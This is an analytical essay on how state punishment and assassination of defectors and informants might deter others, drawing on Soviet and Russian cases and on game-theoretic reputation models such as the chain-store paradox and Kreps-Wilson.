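# Why a reputation for retaliation can deter: state violence against defectors and informants

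## What is a state trying to achieve when it punishes a defector or informant?

Some of the people whom governments trust with secrets change sides. A *defector* leaves the state's service or territory for an adversary, usually taking secrets along. An *informant* stays in place and secretly passes information to the adversary. States punish both, with penalties that range from prison to death. A few states also follow defectors into other countries to kill them, as the Soviet Union did and Russia still does. Scholars classify these killings abroad as *state-sponsored assassination*. *Killing in the Name of the State* (Trenta and Avramov, 2026) defines the term as the peacetime killing or attempted killing of a prominent person whom a state's agencies or proxies have singled out for political reasons.

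The punishment usually comes too late to protect anything. The adversary has already read the documents and questioned the person who brought them. Killing that person recovers nothing, and doing it on foreign soil risks a diplomatic crisis. When Russia poisoned Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the former military intelligence officer, who had sold secrets, had already been tried for treason, imprisoned, pardoned by the president and released in a prisoner exchange eight years earlier, as Hughes (2025) recounts in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*. If a state gains anything from such an act, the gain must come mostly from its effect on other people.

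### Four aims

A state may punish a recent defector to stop them from revealing more secrets. The CIA's *Soviet Use of Assassination and Kidnapping* (1964) describes the great lengths to which the Soviets went to silence intelligence officers who had defected, and cites the murder of Ignace Reiss in 1937 and the unexplained "suicide" of Walter Krivitsky in 1941. Criminologists call this kind of prevention *incapacitation*, because the punishment makes it physically impossible to repeat the offence. It becomes less useful as the defector's questioning proceeds and fewer secrets remain. It gives a state no reason to kill an informant caught at home, since arrest already stops them from passing on information.

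A state's leaders may also want revenge, and punish a traitor for the betrayal itself, regardless of the consequences. Some scholars think this explains most of the Russian cases.

A state may also want to discourage the person it punishes from repeating the act, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, calls *specific deterrence*. This requires a living target, so threats can serve it but killing cannot. In 2019 the Russian press named the American city where Oleg Smolenkov, a former Kremlin official who had defected, was living with his family. Riehle, in *The "KGB Wanted List" and the Evolving Soviet Pursuit of Defectors*, thinks the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, may have deliberately leaked the location to show Smolenkov and others like him that it knew where they were.

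The fourth aim is to deter the "others like him". This is *general deterrence*, which means punishing someone for an act to discourage other people from committing it. According to the CIA paper, some Soviet killings of émigré leaders were meant to show that Moscow could strike its enemies anywhere, and so keep other émigrés from joining the leaders' organisations. CEPA's *War Without End* describes present-day killings of defectors as a signal both to Russia's own services and to people outside them. Hughes came to a similar view of the Skripal attack. The inquiry report calls it "a public statement, for both international and domestic consumption", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Putin bears ‘moral responsibility’ for Novichok death of UK woman, inquiry finds* (2025).

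One killing can serve several of these aims at once, as Trenta and Avramov point out, and officials rarely leave a record of which one motivated them. A state can silence a defector or take revenge in complete secrecy, but it cannot deter others that way.

### The people whose choices matter

The state that lost the secrets decides whether to punish the person who betrayed them, and how visibly. That person has already defected or informed, so for deterrence the punishment serves mainly as an example to colleagues who hold secrets of their own: officers, diplomats, soldiers and scientists. Most of them would never follow, but the state cannot tell which ones might, so it has to warn all of them.

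The adversary's intelligence service tries to recruit those same colleagues with money, resettlement and promises of safety. The government of the country of refuge also has to consider its police, its public and its relations with the punishing state, and it decides how much protection a defector gets. British officials had judged that Skripal was not at significant risk of assassination. Hughes found that judgement reasonable and the risk too low to have called for an entirely new identity.

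A government sheltering a defector sometimes does not know that the state he fled is deciding whether to kill him. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin recalls that in the early 1970s the KGB found a defector in Australia and proposed executing him. The Lowy Institute's *Russian spy case* identifies the target as almost certainly Vladimir Petrov, who had defected there in 1954. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told Kalugin to concentrate on more recent defectors. If Andropov had approved the killing, the Australian government would have faced a murder on its soil and a crisis with Moscow.

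### The potential defector's decision

A simple rule captures how the threat is supposed to work on a colleague who is thinking about leaving. Let G be what the person expects to gain by defecting: money, freedom, a cause served, an escape from a hated boss. Let L be the loss if the state punishes, counting everything the punishment takes away, including the years abroad that the defector would otherwise have enjoyed. Let p be the probability of punishment as the person perceives it. Then the person defects if

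G > p × L

In an invented example, a person would gain G = 50 by defecting and lose L = 100 if punished. If they put the chance of punishment at 40 percent, they expect to lose 40, which is less than 50, so they defect. At 60 percent they expect to lose 60, so they stay. The break-even point is G divided by L, here one half, and any higher perceived probability deters this person.

The word "perceived" matters a great deal. Suppose the state in truth punishes eight defectors in ten, but its officers believe the figure is three in ten. They expect to lose 30, and they leave. Suppose instead that it punishes one in ten and they believe it is six in ten. They stay. What acts on the decision is the state's *reputation*, meaning what observers believe about how it will act, given what they have seen it do. (Game theorists often model this as a guess about whether the state is a *committed type*,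 one that punishes every time, whatever the cost.)

The same arithmetic can illustrate what a single killing could achieve. Suppose it raises the perceived probability across a whole service from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the expected loss rises from 40 to 60. The killing changes the decision only for officers whose gain, G, falls between 40 and 60. Officers with a G of 30 would not have defected anyway, and those with a G of 90 still will. The rule can't be used to work out how many officers in a real service fall within that range.

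Nagin notes that the certainty of punishment, p, is a chain of probabilities, each conditional on the one before. To punish a defector abroad, the state might have to find the person, decide to strike, and then strike successfully. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 (again illustrative), p is 0.1 and the expected loss is only 10. A state with a fearsome reputation for willingness to punish can still deter poorly because people doubt that it could find them. For an informant on the state's own territory, the main uncertainty is detection, and punishment is close to certain once the state has found the informant.

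### Why a harsher punishment does not make up for a small chance of it

In theory, a harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being punished, because the rule depends only on the product of the probability of punishment (p) and the loss it imposes (L). A one-in-two chance of losing 100 therefore deters as well as a one-in-twenty chance of losing 1,000. For this reason, Durlauf and Nagin hold the product constant in a formal model of crime policy when they compare different mixes of certainty and severity.

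But the state can raise L only so far. At p = 0.01, cancelling a gain of 50 requires an L of 5,000, fifty times the loss in the example. If 100 already stands for death, the state has nothing fifty times worse to threaten. It can raise L by threatening relatives too, but that added loss is also multiplied by the small p, and when p is zero, no L is large enough.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that people give severity even less weight than the rule does. Tyler (2024) reviews this literature and ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Some of the studies that Nagin relies on fit this ranking. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious conviction had arrest rates only about 20 percent below those of a comparable group. Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia,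 had no apparent deterrent effect, and offending in Florida barely dipped at 18, when adult penalties begin. By contrast, the threat of a short spell in jail did get people to pay overdue fines when it was imminent and nearly certain.

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, concludes that even very severe punishment does not deter people who think they are unlikely to be caught. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a more careful version of this claim, that severity does deter, but only when punishment is certain enough to make the threat credible. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review of 34 studies, also treats the effect of severity as dependent on certainty.

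The exact weights could differ between intelligence officers and car thieves or drug dealers, because most defectors defect only once and the penalty may be death. But a very small chance of being punished still greatly reduces the expected penalty.

Soviet practice offers a rough check. Riehle examines two editions of the KGB's wanted list. A partial copy of the 1969 edition covers 475 people, 227 of whom had been sentenced to death. The 1979 edition has 800 entries and 167 death sentences. Yet Riehle judges that after the Second World War the KGB targeted only a small, unknown number of defectors for assassination, and Kalugin knew of eight killings, some of them of dissidents. Even if all eight victims had been among the 227 people sentenced to death in the 1969 copy, under 4 percent of that group would have been killed. With L at 100, the expected loss would be less than 4.

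Potential defectors did not know the true rate of retaliation, though. The CIA paper notes that the sudden death of anyone with known anti-Soviet views immediately raised suspicion of Moscow, and that Soviet intelligence undoubtedly got credit for successes it had not achieved. Potential defectors may therefore have greatly overestimated p, the probability of retaliation, without any effort by the KGB.

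The rule assumes that people weigh their options, but not everyone does. An early CIA paper on defection found that many, perhaps most, of the enlisted men who left the Soviet army appeared to have acted on impulse. The rule also sets the value of staying loyal at zero, which is right only if loyal people are safe. A working threat therefore has to include *assurance*, the promise that those who comply will not be punished. A state that purges its loyal officers along with its traitors no longer offers that assurance.

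### Execution at home and killing abroad

The phrase "killing a traitor" covers two different acts. One is execution after a trial on the state's own territory, which is the usual case for an informant. The state holds the prisoner, runs the court and decides how much to announce. The other is a killing in another country without its government's consent, which is almost always illegal under international law.

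Soviet defectors fell between the two. Courts often sentenced them to death in their absence, usually within two years of their leaving. The KGB could then lure them home to face the sentence, using a relative or friend as bait, recruit them again as sources in their new jobs, or, in extreme cases, kill them abroad. Russia placed a moratorium on death sentences in 1996, so, as Riehle notes, nobody it has pursued abroad since then was under one. But a 2006 law allows the president to authorise the military and the special services to kill outside Russia to counter threats to the country.

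### Secret, exposed and acknowledged acts

A trial at home usually leaves no doubt about who did the punishing. A killing abroad may leave a great deal, and how much depends on more than the killer's precautions. Trenta, Avramov and Duroy, in *A is for (State-sponsored) Assassination*, separate three scales that people tend to run together:

- *Covert or overt*: whether the state hides its hand when it acts.
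- *Exposed or unexposed*: whether anyone else discovers the act and publicises it.
- *Acknowledged or unacknowledged*: whether the state admits to it. *Acknowledgement* here means a state's own admission, as distinct from *attribution*, an observer's judgement about who was responsible.

The KGB secretly killed the Ukrainian émigré writer Lev Rebet in Munich in 1957. Officials attributed his death to a heart attack until the assassin, Bogdan Stashinsky, surrendered to the West German police in 1961. Until then, the killing had silenced Rebet but had given other émigrés no warning.

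The killer often cannot control whether a killing is exposed, since that depends on whether someone else finds it useful to publish. Even friendly governments sometimes do, as when Canada and the United States publicly accused India in 2023.

Most cases fall between secrecy and open acknowledgment. After Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian military pilot who had defected to Ukraine, was found shot dead in Spain, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service called him "a moral corpse". The historian Rory Cormac discusses that remark alongside the denials, according to which Ukrainian intelligence had planted a fake body. This is *implausible deniability*, in which a state denies an act that most observers believe it committed.

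Some scholars read such killings as a *costly signal*, in which the harm a state suffers from being found out is part of the message. Observers believe the signal because a state without the claimed resolve or ability would not find the killing worthwhile. Even a feeble denial may weaken the message, because every officer in a service can privately conclude that the state did it without being sure that the others have concluded the same. *Common knowledge* requires that everyone knows, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. An open admission creates it at once, while a rumour may never do so.

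## Why would anyone believe the threat, when the damage is already done?

Killing a defector recovers no secrets and can lead to sanctions and expelled diplomats. A colleague who is thinking of leaving may therefore conclude that officials will be angry for a while and then do nothing.

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used an example about shops to show that the natural answer, that the state would kill to warn everybody else, is harder to defend than it looks. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes the game. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local trader decides whether to open a competing shop. If the trader opens one, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war that earns both sides nothing. If the trader stays out, the chain earns 5.

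It seems like common sense for a chain store to start a few early price wars to frighten the remaining traders. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, calculates that seven price wars, followed by nine towns where nobody dares to open a shop, bring in 45, while sharing the market in all 20 towns brings in only 40. Yet a perfectly rational chain store facing perfectly rational traders never starts a price war. Selten called this the *chain-store paradox*.

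### Ten people who might defect

The same game fits a state whose secrets are known to ten people. They decide one after another whether to defect, and each sees what happened to those who went before. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses simple payoffs for the chain store, which apply here as follows.

| What happens | The person gets | An uncommitted state gets | A committed type gets |
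|---|---|---|---|
| The person stays loyal | 0 | a | a |
| The person defects and the state lets them go | b | 0 | −1 |
| The person defects and the state punishes them | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

An *uncommitted* state finds punishment costly and gets no satisfaction from it. A committed type would rather punish than not, even with nobody watching.

The number b is the break-even chance of punishment described earlier, G divided by L, with L set to 1. It lies between 0 and 1. The number a is what a person's loyalty is worth to the state, and it must be greater than 1, which is what the state loses by punishing. The examples below use b = 0.5 and a = 2 as illustrative values.

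Suppose everyone knows that the state is uncommitted. Punishing the tenth person for defecting would lower the state's payoff by 1 and deter nobody, because no one comes after them. The tenth person can see that the state will let them go, so they defect. Punishing the ninth wouldn't deter the tenth, who will defect anyway, so the state will let the ninth go too, and the ninth defects. The same reasoning applies to everyone else back to the first, so all ten defect and the state punishes nobody. Its payoff is 0, when it would have been 20 if all ten had stayed loyal. Game theorists call this reasoning from the end *backward induction*.

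Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that this conclusion is very odd. Even if the state had somehow executed the first nine defectors, the tenth would still feel sure of mercy, because the tenth would have derived that belief from logic alone.

In another pair of plans that fit together, the state intends to punish every defector and nobody defects. Neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone, and the threat is no burden to the state as long as nobody tests it. Kreps and Wilson set this solution aside because it relies on a threat that the state would not want to carry out if someone did defect.

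A real intelligence service has no known last defector, but Milgrom and Roberts find that making the game endless helps only a little. A state that cares enough about the future can then rationally punish every defector, because there is always somebody left to warn. But it can also rationally punish nobody, with everyone defecting, or spare every hundredth person while punishing all the others. An endless future makes deterrence possible but gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives.

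### What a small doubt changes

Backward induction requires complete confidence that the state will act sensibly. Rosenthal tested whether people would rely on such confidence by giving them a hypothetical choice. You can take a guaranteed sum of money or let a stranger decide whether you both get nothing or the stranger gets one dollar and you get a million. A sensible stranger would take the dollar. Rosenthal assured people that the stranger was very sensible, but they still said they would settle for a guaranteed sum of less than a million. A potential defector who relies on backward induction is risking their life on the assumption that a government will act sensibly.

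Rosenthal thought that such doubts would build up. If the tenth person sees some chance that the state will punish them, by mistake or for a reason the model leaves out, the state has a little to gain from punishing the ninth. That makes the state more likely to punish the ninth, so it has more to gain from punishing the eighth. The effect grows with each step back, and the first few people may have good reason to fear punishment.

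In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, turned this doubt into an exact theory. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the ten people think there is a small chance that the state is a committed type, such as a leader who wants revenge for its own sake. Milgrom and Roberts get much the same results by leaving the state's payoffs unchanged and letting people suspect that it follows a fixed rule, either always punishing or never punishing.

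Write q for the belief in a committed type, meaning the probability that observers give it. A committed type punishes every time, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, takes a simple form here:

belief after a punishment = belief before it ÷ chance of that punishment

The overall chance of punishment accounts for both a committed state, which is certain to punish, and an uncommitted one, which may be bluffing. Observers learn more from seeing punishment the less likely they thought it was, and they learn nothing if they were already certain of it.

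When only one person is left, an uncommitted state has no reason to punish. So the chance of punishment is q, and the person stays loyal if q is greater than b.

With two people left and q below b, an uncommitted state bluffs some of the time, just often enough that a punishment raises the last person's belief to exactly b. If it never bluffed, the last person would take a punishment as proof that the state was committed, and would stay loyal. A bluff would then gain the state 2 and lose it 1, so it would want to bluff. If it always bluffed, the last person would learn nothing from a punishment and would defect anyway, so the bluff would be wasted. When the belief is exactly b, the last person is indifferent between defecting and staying loyal. They stay loyal with probability 1/a, here one half, which makes the state's expected gain from a bluff equal to its loss.

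According to the formula, a belief that rises from q to b implies a chance of punishment of q/b. So the person who decides with two left stays loyal if q/b is greater than b, that is, if q is greater than b². With three left, a punishment must lift the belief to b², so the chance of punishment is q/b² and the person stays if q is greater than b³. The general rule is that, with n people left to decide, the next one stays loyal if

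q > bⁿ

Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so even a tiny suspicion that the state is committed to retaliating is enough to deter a person near the front of a long queue.

### The ten people again

Suppose, again for illustration, that the ten people start out believing there is a one-in-twenty chance that the state is a committed type.

| Person | People left to decide (n) | Belief needed to deter (0.5ⁿ) | Chance of punishment at a belief of 0.05 | Choice |
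|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | Stays loyal |
| Second to fifth | 9 to 6 | 0.002 to 0.016 | 1 | Stay loyal |
| Sixth | 5 | 0.031 | 0.8 | Stays loyal |
| Seventh | 4 | 0.063 | 0.4 | Defects |

The first six stay loyal. Deterrence fails only among the last four.

The seventh person's 0.4 chance of being punished follows from the formula. A punishment with four people left has to raise the belief that the state is committed from 0.05 to 0.5³, or 0.125, so the overall chance of punishment is 0.05 ÷ 0.125 = 0.4. A committed state accounts for 0.05 of this, and an uncommitted state has to account for the other 0.35. The state is uncommitted with probability 0.95, so an uncommitted state punishes with a probability of 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.37. The seventh person defects because a 40 percent chance of punishment is below the 50 percent needed to deter them.

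The state lets the seventh person go unpunished with probability 0.6. Everyone then knows that it is uncommitted, and the last three defect without fear. If it instead punishes the seventh person, which happens with probability 0.4, the believed probability that it is committed rises to 0.125, and the eighth person is exactly undecided about whether to defect.

An uncommitted state can expect to earn 12 from this game, all of it from the first six people. It would earn nothing if it were common knowledge that it was uncommitted, and 20 if it could bind itself to punish. A 5 percent doubt therefore gives it more than half of what it would earn with full commitment, even though the doubt is mistaken in this case.

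With 1,000 people in the queue and the same figures, the first 996 would stay loyal, because the number at the end whom the threat cannot reliably deter does not depend on the size of the service. Kreps and Wilson note that even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough when more than ten people have yet to decide. But the result is quite sensitive to temptation. If b is 0.8, because the people hate the regime or the adversary pays well, deterring the first of ten people requires a belief of 0.107, so a belief of 0.05 deters none of them reliably. The state must also care about the future. For a = 2, Kreps and Wilson require it to value a benefit one step ahead at more than a third of an immediate one. A leadership that values it at less lets the first defector go.

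The threat can deter even when the only doubt is about what other people know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which the first person to decide knows that the incumbent (here, the state) is uncommitted, and the incumbent knows this, but it isn't sure whether the second person knows. Punishing the first person lowers the state's payoff by 0.2, while the second person's loyalty raises it by 1. If there is an even chance that the second person can still be fooled, punishing brings an expected gain of 0.5, which exceeds the loss of 0.2. The state would therefore punish the first person to mislead the second, and the first person stays loyal to avoid this. Every officer in a service could privately think the leadership soft and still have reason to fear it, as long as none of them could be sure that the others thought so too.

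### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that an analyst free to choose the small doubt could probably get almost any outcome from a game like this. Game theory doesn't determine which doubt to choose, so the 0.05 in the example has to come from outside the model, such as from a service's history or what its officers think of the leader.

Kreps and Wilson also had to rule out some perverse readings of the evidence. In one formally consistent solution, observers treat a punishment as a sign of weakness, so the state never punishes and no event ever contradicts them. Kreps and Wilson exclude this by assuming that a punishment never lowers observers' belief that the state is committed to punishing. The assumption is reasonable, but some people might well see the poisoning of an elderly exile as panic, and the model doesn't cover them.

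Trockel thought that deterrence could be rational even without any doubt about payoffs. The state's choice between punishing and sparing matters only if the person defects, so Trockel argued that the model could have the state choose first, in secret, without changing anything. The potential defector then has to guess what the state has already decided, and guessing that it has decided to punish can be consistent with full rationality on both sides. I doubt this argument would reassure or alarm many officers enough to affect what they do.

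Planning retaliation in advance doesn't by itself make the threat credible, because the state can still change the plan once the person has defected, which is why the threat was doubtful in the first place.

### Threats that the state seldom has to carry out

In the ten-person game, punishment is most certain at the start, but the state never has to inflict it then because none of the first six people defects. Someone counting killings would therefore find none in the period when the threat worked best, just as they would find none in a state whose officers did not want to leave.

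Suppose the first person defects anyway, perhaps on impulse. The state punishes whether or not it is committed, because even an uncommitted state loses only 1 by punishing and keeps the loyalty of the next five people, which is worth 10. Since both types would punish, observers learn nothing from the killing, and their belief that the state is committed stays at 0.05. Letting the person go would have cut it to zero. An early killing therefore preserves the state's reputation without raising it. A killing can raise the perceived chance of punishment only if observers thought the state might have let the person go.

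Kreps and Wilson concede that reputation in their model is easily destroyed, and they think its power comes partly from this fragility. In the model, sparing a single defector ends deterrence for good. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet record, because the KGB seems to have killed only a few percent of the defectors whom Soviet courts had sentenced to death. Explaining real killings requires a richer model, in which some people defect whatever the threat, the state often can't reach them, and observers see only part of what happens.

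Milgrom and Roberts allow for people whose situation is so bad that they would defect even if punishment were certain. The state punishes them to deter everyone else, so punishments do occur, though rarely. Milgrom and Roberts also expect an early test, because until somebody has defected, observers can't rule out that the state never punishes anyone. That possibility tempts people whom a proven threat would deter, and a single punishment rules it out.

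They also calculate how many defections a state that always punishes would have to endure. Suppose a one-in-four chance of punishment would deter even the most tempted person. If people start with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the state punishes automatically, at most four of them will ever defect, however many have the chance. With a suspicion of one in a million the limit is nine, and with one in a billion it is fourteen. The limits are this low because people defect only if they put the chance of punishment below one in four, so each punishment they see must at least quadruple their suspicion. After four punishments, a suspicion of one in a thousand has grown to more than one in four, which is enough to deter everyone.

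A reputation for retaliation is more valuable to a state that can use it more often. A state with thousands of people who know its secrets therefore has more reason to kill a defector or informant than a state with a few dozen.

Limited reach is a more serious obstacle. If the state has an even chance of finding a defector and an even chance of then striking successfully, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of punishment is only 0.25 even when everyone is certain it will try. A person with a b of 0.5 would therefore leave. But limited reach also protects a reputation, because a living defector no longer proves that the state is uncommitted. The state may have tried and failed. If an uncommitted state never tries, one survivor lowers a belief of 0.05 that the state is committed only to about 0.04. This may be how the KGB's reputation outlasted so many living defectors.

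A defector leaves only once, but the adversary's intelligence service recruits year after year and has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse a contest between two players who each have a reputation to protect and are unsure how tough the other is. In each round, each side has a small chance of giving in. The longer both carry on, the tougher each looks to the other. Two governments could therefore keep up a long series of recruitments and reprisals that neither wants. If only one side has a reputation at stake, the other has little reason to bluff.

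### How reputations fade

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result. A state can't publicly bind itself to the policy that would serve it best. But if observers give some positive probability, however small, to its being a type that always follows that policy, a sufficiently patient state does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it had bound itself. This resolves the problem with the endless game, in which punishing everybody and punishing nobody were both rational. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, likewise present the result as showing that a small doubt about a player's type overturns the theorem that almost anything can happen.

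When one side moves first, observers can't always tell how the other side planned to respond. If everyone stays loyal, nobody finds out whether the state would have punished a defector. That does the state little harm, since its plan stays hidden only while people are doing what it wants. A secret killing is a bigger problem for the state because it hides a punishment that was actually carried out. Until Lev Rebet's assassin confessed, his fellow émigrés could not tell whether the Soviet Union had killed him or left him alone.

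*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, a 1992 sequel by Fudenberg and Levine, covers the case where observers see only imperfect signs of what the long-lived player did. The earlier result still holds if observers can statistically infer the policy from the outcomes. Officers therefore don't need to know the truth about every death, as long as defectors die more often under a state that hunts them than under one that doesn't, and the officers can eventually notice the difference.

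Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found that when observers see a player's actions imperfectly, the player can't permanently keep up a reputation for behaviour it would not choose if everyone knew its type. Observers almost surely learn the player's true type in the end.

If officers can observe perfectly whether the state retaliates, skipping a single killing reveals that the state is uncommitted, so even an uncommitted state skips none. When observation is imperfect, a defector who survives might just have hidden well. Suppose officers are 95 percent sure that the state is committed, and that a defector has an 80 percent chance of surviving for some years if it is and a 95 percent chance if it isn't (the figures are illustrative). One survivor then lowers the officers' confidence from 95 to 94 percent. The state has avoided a diplomatic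 crisis with almost no damage to its reputation, and it will be tempted to do the same next time. But after twenty survivors in a row, the officers' confidence is down to 38 percent.

In the simplest equilibria, an uncommitted state could not avoid this by copying a committed type exactly. If it did, no death or survival would change observers' belief about which type it was, so the state would have no reason to carry out the next killing.

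The two results are compatible because the gains that Fudenberg and Levine describe are an average over the whole game, calculated at the start, and a long profitable period can come before the reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues give an example in which a patient player could average a payoff of up to 2 if observers saw everything. If observers instead see a favourable sign 90 percent of the time after the good action and 20 percent of the time after the bad one, the maximum drops to about 1.86. A small doubt about the player's type then raises the expected average back to nearly 2, even though the doubt eventually disappears.

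Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the player, such as occasional changes in the player's type. A new leader would renew that uncertainty. Officers who had learned what to expect from the old leader would have to learn again, and they would learn more from a killing early in the new leader's rule than from one in the twentieth year.

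### Why words alone are weak

A state can't avoid this expense by announcing that it kills traitors, because an uncommitted state would make the same announcement. It too gains from frightening people, and it loses nothing by making the announcement. Officers who believed with probability 0.05 that the state was committed would still believe it with probability 0.05 afterwards. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Such messages can inform people when speaker and listener want the same thing, but a state and an officer who is thinking of leaving want different things.

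A costly signal can do better if it meets a condition that the economist Michael Spence stated in the 1970s, in work on why employers value education. Applied to killings, the condition is that a committed type gains more from being believed than it loses by killing, while an uncommitted state gains less than it loses. Suppose, again for illustration, that being believed is worth 10 to either. If a committed type loses 6 by killing and an uncommitted state loses 14, only the committed type kills, so observers who see a killing can be sure the killer is committed. If the uncommitted state loses only 8, both kill and observers learn nothing. The early punishments in the ten-person game fail Spence's condition because the punisher gives up 1 to protect 10, which makes bluffing worthwhile.

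A killing therefore isn't informative just because it has serious consequences for the state behind it. It also has to be harder for a state that lacks the resolve or ability to punish defectors. This may be true of resolve, if a committed leadership minds sanctions less than an uncommitted one. The case is stronger for ability. A state with no agents abroad can't have a defector shot in Spain, so a killing that observers can trace to a state is good evidence that it can kill defectors abroad, whatever they think of its motives.

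In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to back a threat. It can *sink costs* by spending resources now that it can't recover, whatever happens later. Or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to be worse off later if it doesn't carry out the threat.

A state that kills a defector bears the consequences whether or not another officer defects. Diplomats expelled over the killing, for example, stay expelled either way. The killing may change what officers believe about the state, but it doesn't change what the state will want to do next time.

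Tying hands changes the state's incentive to punish. Suppose a president vows in public to punish every traitor, and would lose t in support at home for letting one go. If t is greater than the 1 that the state loses by punishing, even an uncommitted state prefers to punish the tenth defector. Selten's argument assumes that this last defector goes unpunished, so it no longer applies, and the threat is believable even to people who know the state is uncommitted.

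It is not clear that states have ever committed themselves this firmly to retaliating. Russia's 2006 law lets the president order killings abroad but doesn't oblige him to. The law may still help deter, since Kreps and Wilson point out that a threat can work if punishment is possible and looks as if it might be worthwhile. Soviet death sentences came closer to a binding promise, but the KGB seldom tried to carry them out abroad, so leaving them unexecuted cannot have done the Soviet state much harm.

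## Who has to know that the state did it, and must the knowledge be public?

The models of reputation mostly assume that everyone sees each punishment and knows what it was for. A real officer may hear only that a former colleague has died abroad. The news deters that officer only if they draw four conclusions from it:

1. Somebody killed the former colleague.
2. The killer was acting for the state.
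3. The state's reason was the betrayal.
4. The state could do the same to the officer.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The first failed for Lev Rebet's fellow émigrés, who heard only of a heart attack. If a defector has gone into business with criminals, the criminals are suspects too. Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer who was assassinated in London in 2006, had spent his exile publicly accusing Vladimir Putin of serious crimes. An officer who meant to defect and keep quiet could have taken his death as punishment for speaking out. Sergei Skripal lived in England under his own name, so a more cautious person might have expected to be harder to find.

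These doubts compound, so an officer who is 90 percent sure of each conclusion, given the ones before it, is only 66 percent sure of all four.

### How far one death should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much an officer should learn from a death whose cause is uncertain. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the officer initially sees a 10 percent chance that the state hunts defectors. If it does, a given defector has a 5 percent chance of dying in suspicious circumstances within a few years. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 percent, because some defectors die in accidents, kill themselves or are killed by private enemies.

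Imagine 1,000 defectors, each from a different state that the officer knows equally little about. On the officer's figures, 100 of those states hunt defectors, and 5 of the 100 people who fled them die suspiciously. The other 900 states don't, yet 9 of the 900 people who fled them die suspiciously as well. So of 14 suspicious deaths, 5 come from states that hunt, and the officer's belief should rise from 0.10 to 5/14, or about 0.36. As a formula:

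(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.36

The result changes a great deal with the way the death looks.

| How the death looks | Chance if the state hunts defectors | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Suspicious | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| The evidence points almost only to the state | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.92 |

In every row, the chance of the death is 0.05 if the state hunts defectors. The rows differ in the chance that the death would have happened without the state, and the belief depends on the ratio of the first chance to the second. That ratio is 1.25 for the death that looks natural, 5 for the suspicious one and 100 for the one that points almost only to the state.

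Several ambiguous deaths can together be strong evidence that the state retaliates. If each death is independent evidence, three suspicious deaths raise the belief that it does to about 0.93, slightly higher than a single death that points almost only to the state. About twenty natural-looking deaths would be needed to raise it above 0.9, and most officers would have retired by then.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Russia used the nerve agent Novichok because Putin wants the world to know who was responsible, since only states produce it and a gun would have been easier to deny. Novichok is good evidence of state involvement, because very few private killers could get hold of it. The claim about Putin's wishes is less certain, because the people who chose the poison may have expected nobody to identify it. Their intention makes no difference to what the officer believes,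 as long as somebody does identify the poison and the officer hears about it.

The threat is still weaker when the state can reach few defectors. In this example, even an officer certain that the state hunts defectors would face only a 5 percent chance of a suspicious death. To frighten people with much to gain by leaving, a killing also has to raise their estimate of how often the state succeeds.

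### Whose belief matters

Two people can learn about the same death and rightly reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. For the suspicious death with a ratio of 5, a newspaper reader who began with a 0.10 probability that the state did it ends at 0.36. An officer who has heard superiors talk about traitors and began at 0.5 ends at 0.83, while a sceptical foreigner who began at 0.01 stays below 0.05. A killing can therefore convince the service's officers while leaving outsiders unsure.

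For general deterrence, only the beliefs of people who might defect or inform matter. Foreign governments' beliefs affect the consequences the state faces, but not an officer's decision whether to defect or inform. Foreign journalists may be certain that a state killed someone while its own officers, who read only the domestic press, think the adversary did it.

The historian Adrian Hänni, in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, divides the possible audiences of a covert act into three groups. *Internal signalling* is aimed at members of the state's own intelligence services or its political leaders. Hänni's main example is the KGB's killing of defectors. The KGB also acted out of hatred and to prevent further damage, but Hänni thinks that from the 1960s at the latest its main purpose was to warn serving officers that "a traitor is his own murderer."

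*Peer signalling* means sending a message to allies or rivals, including other intelligence services. In 1978 Wadi Haddad, a Palestinian militant leader, died slowly in an East Berlin hospital after the Israeli intelligence service, the Mossad, had attacked him. The Mossad's head of counterterrorism, Shimshon Yitzhaki, later explained that stories of such suffering reach other militants, frighten them and lead them into mistakes. Such stories can spread among people who know one another without any newspaper printing them. When a state kills a defector, the most relevant rival is the service that recruits defectors. If its officers believe the threat, they have to offer the next recruit more money or better protection.

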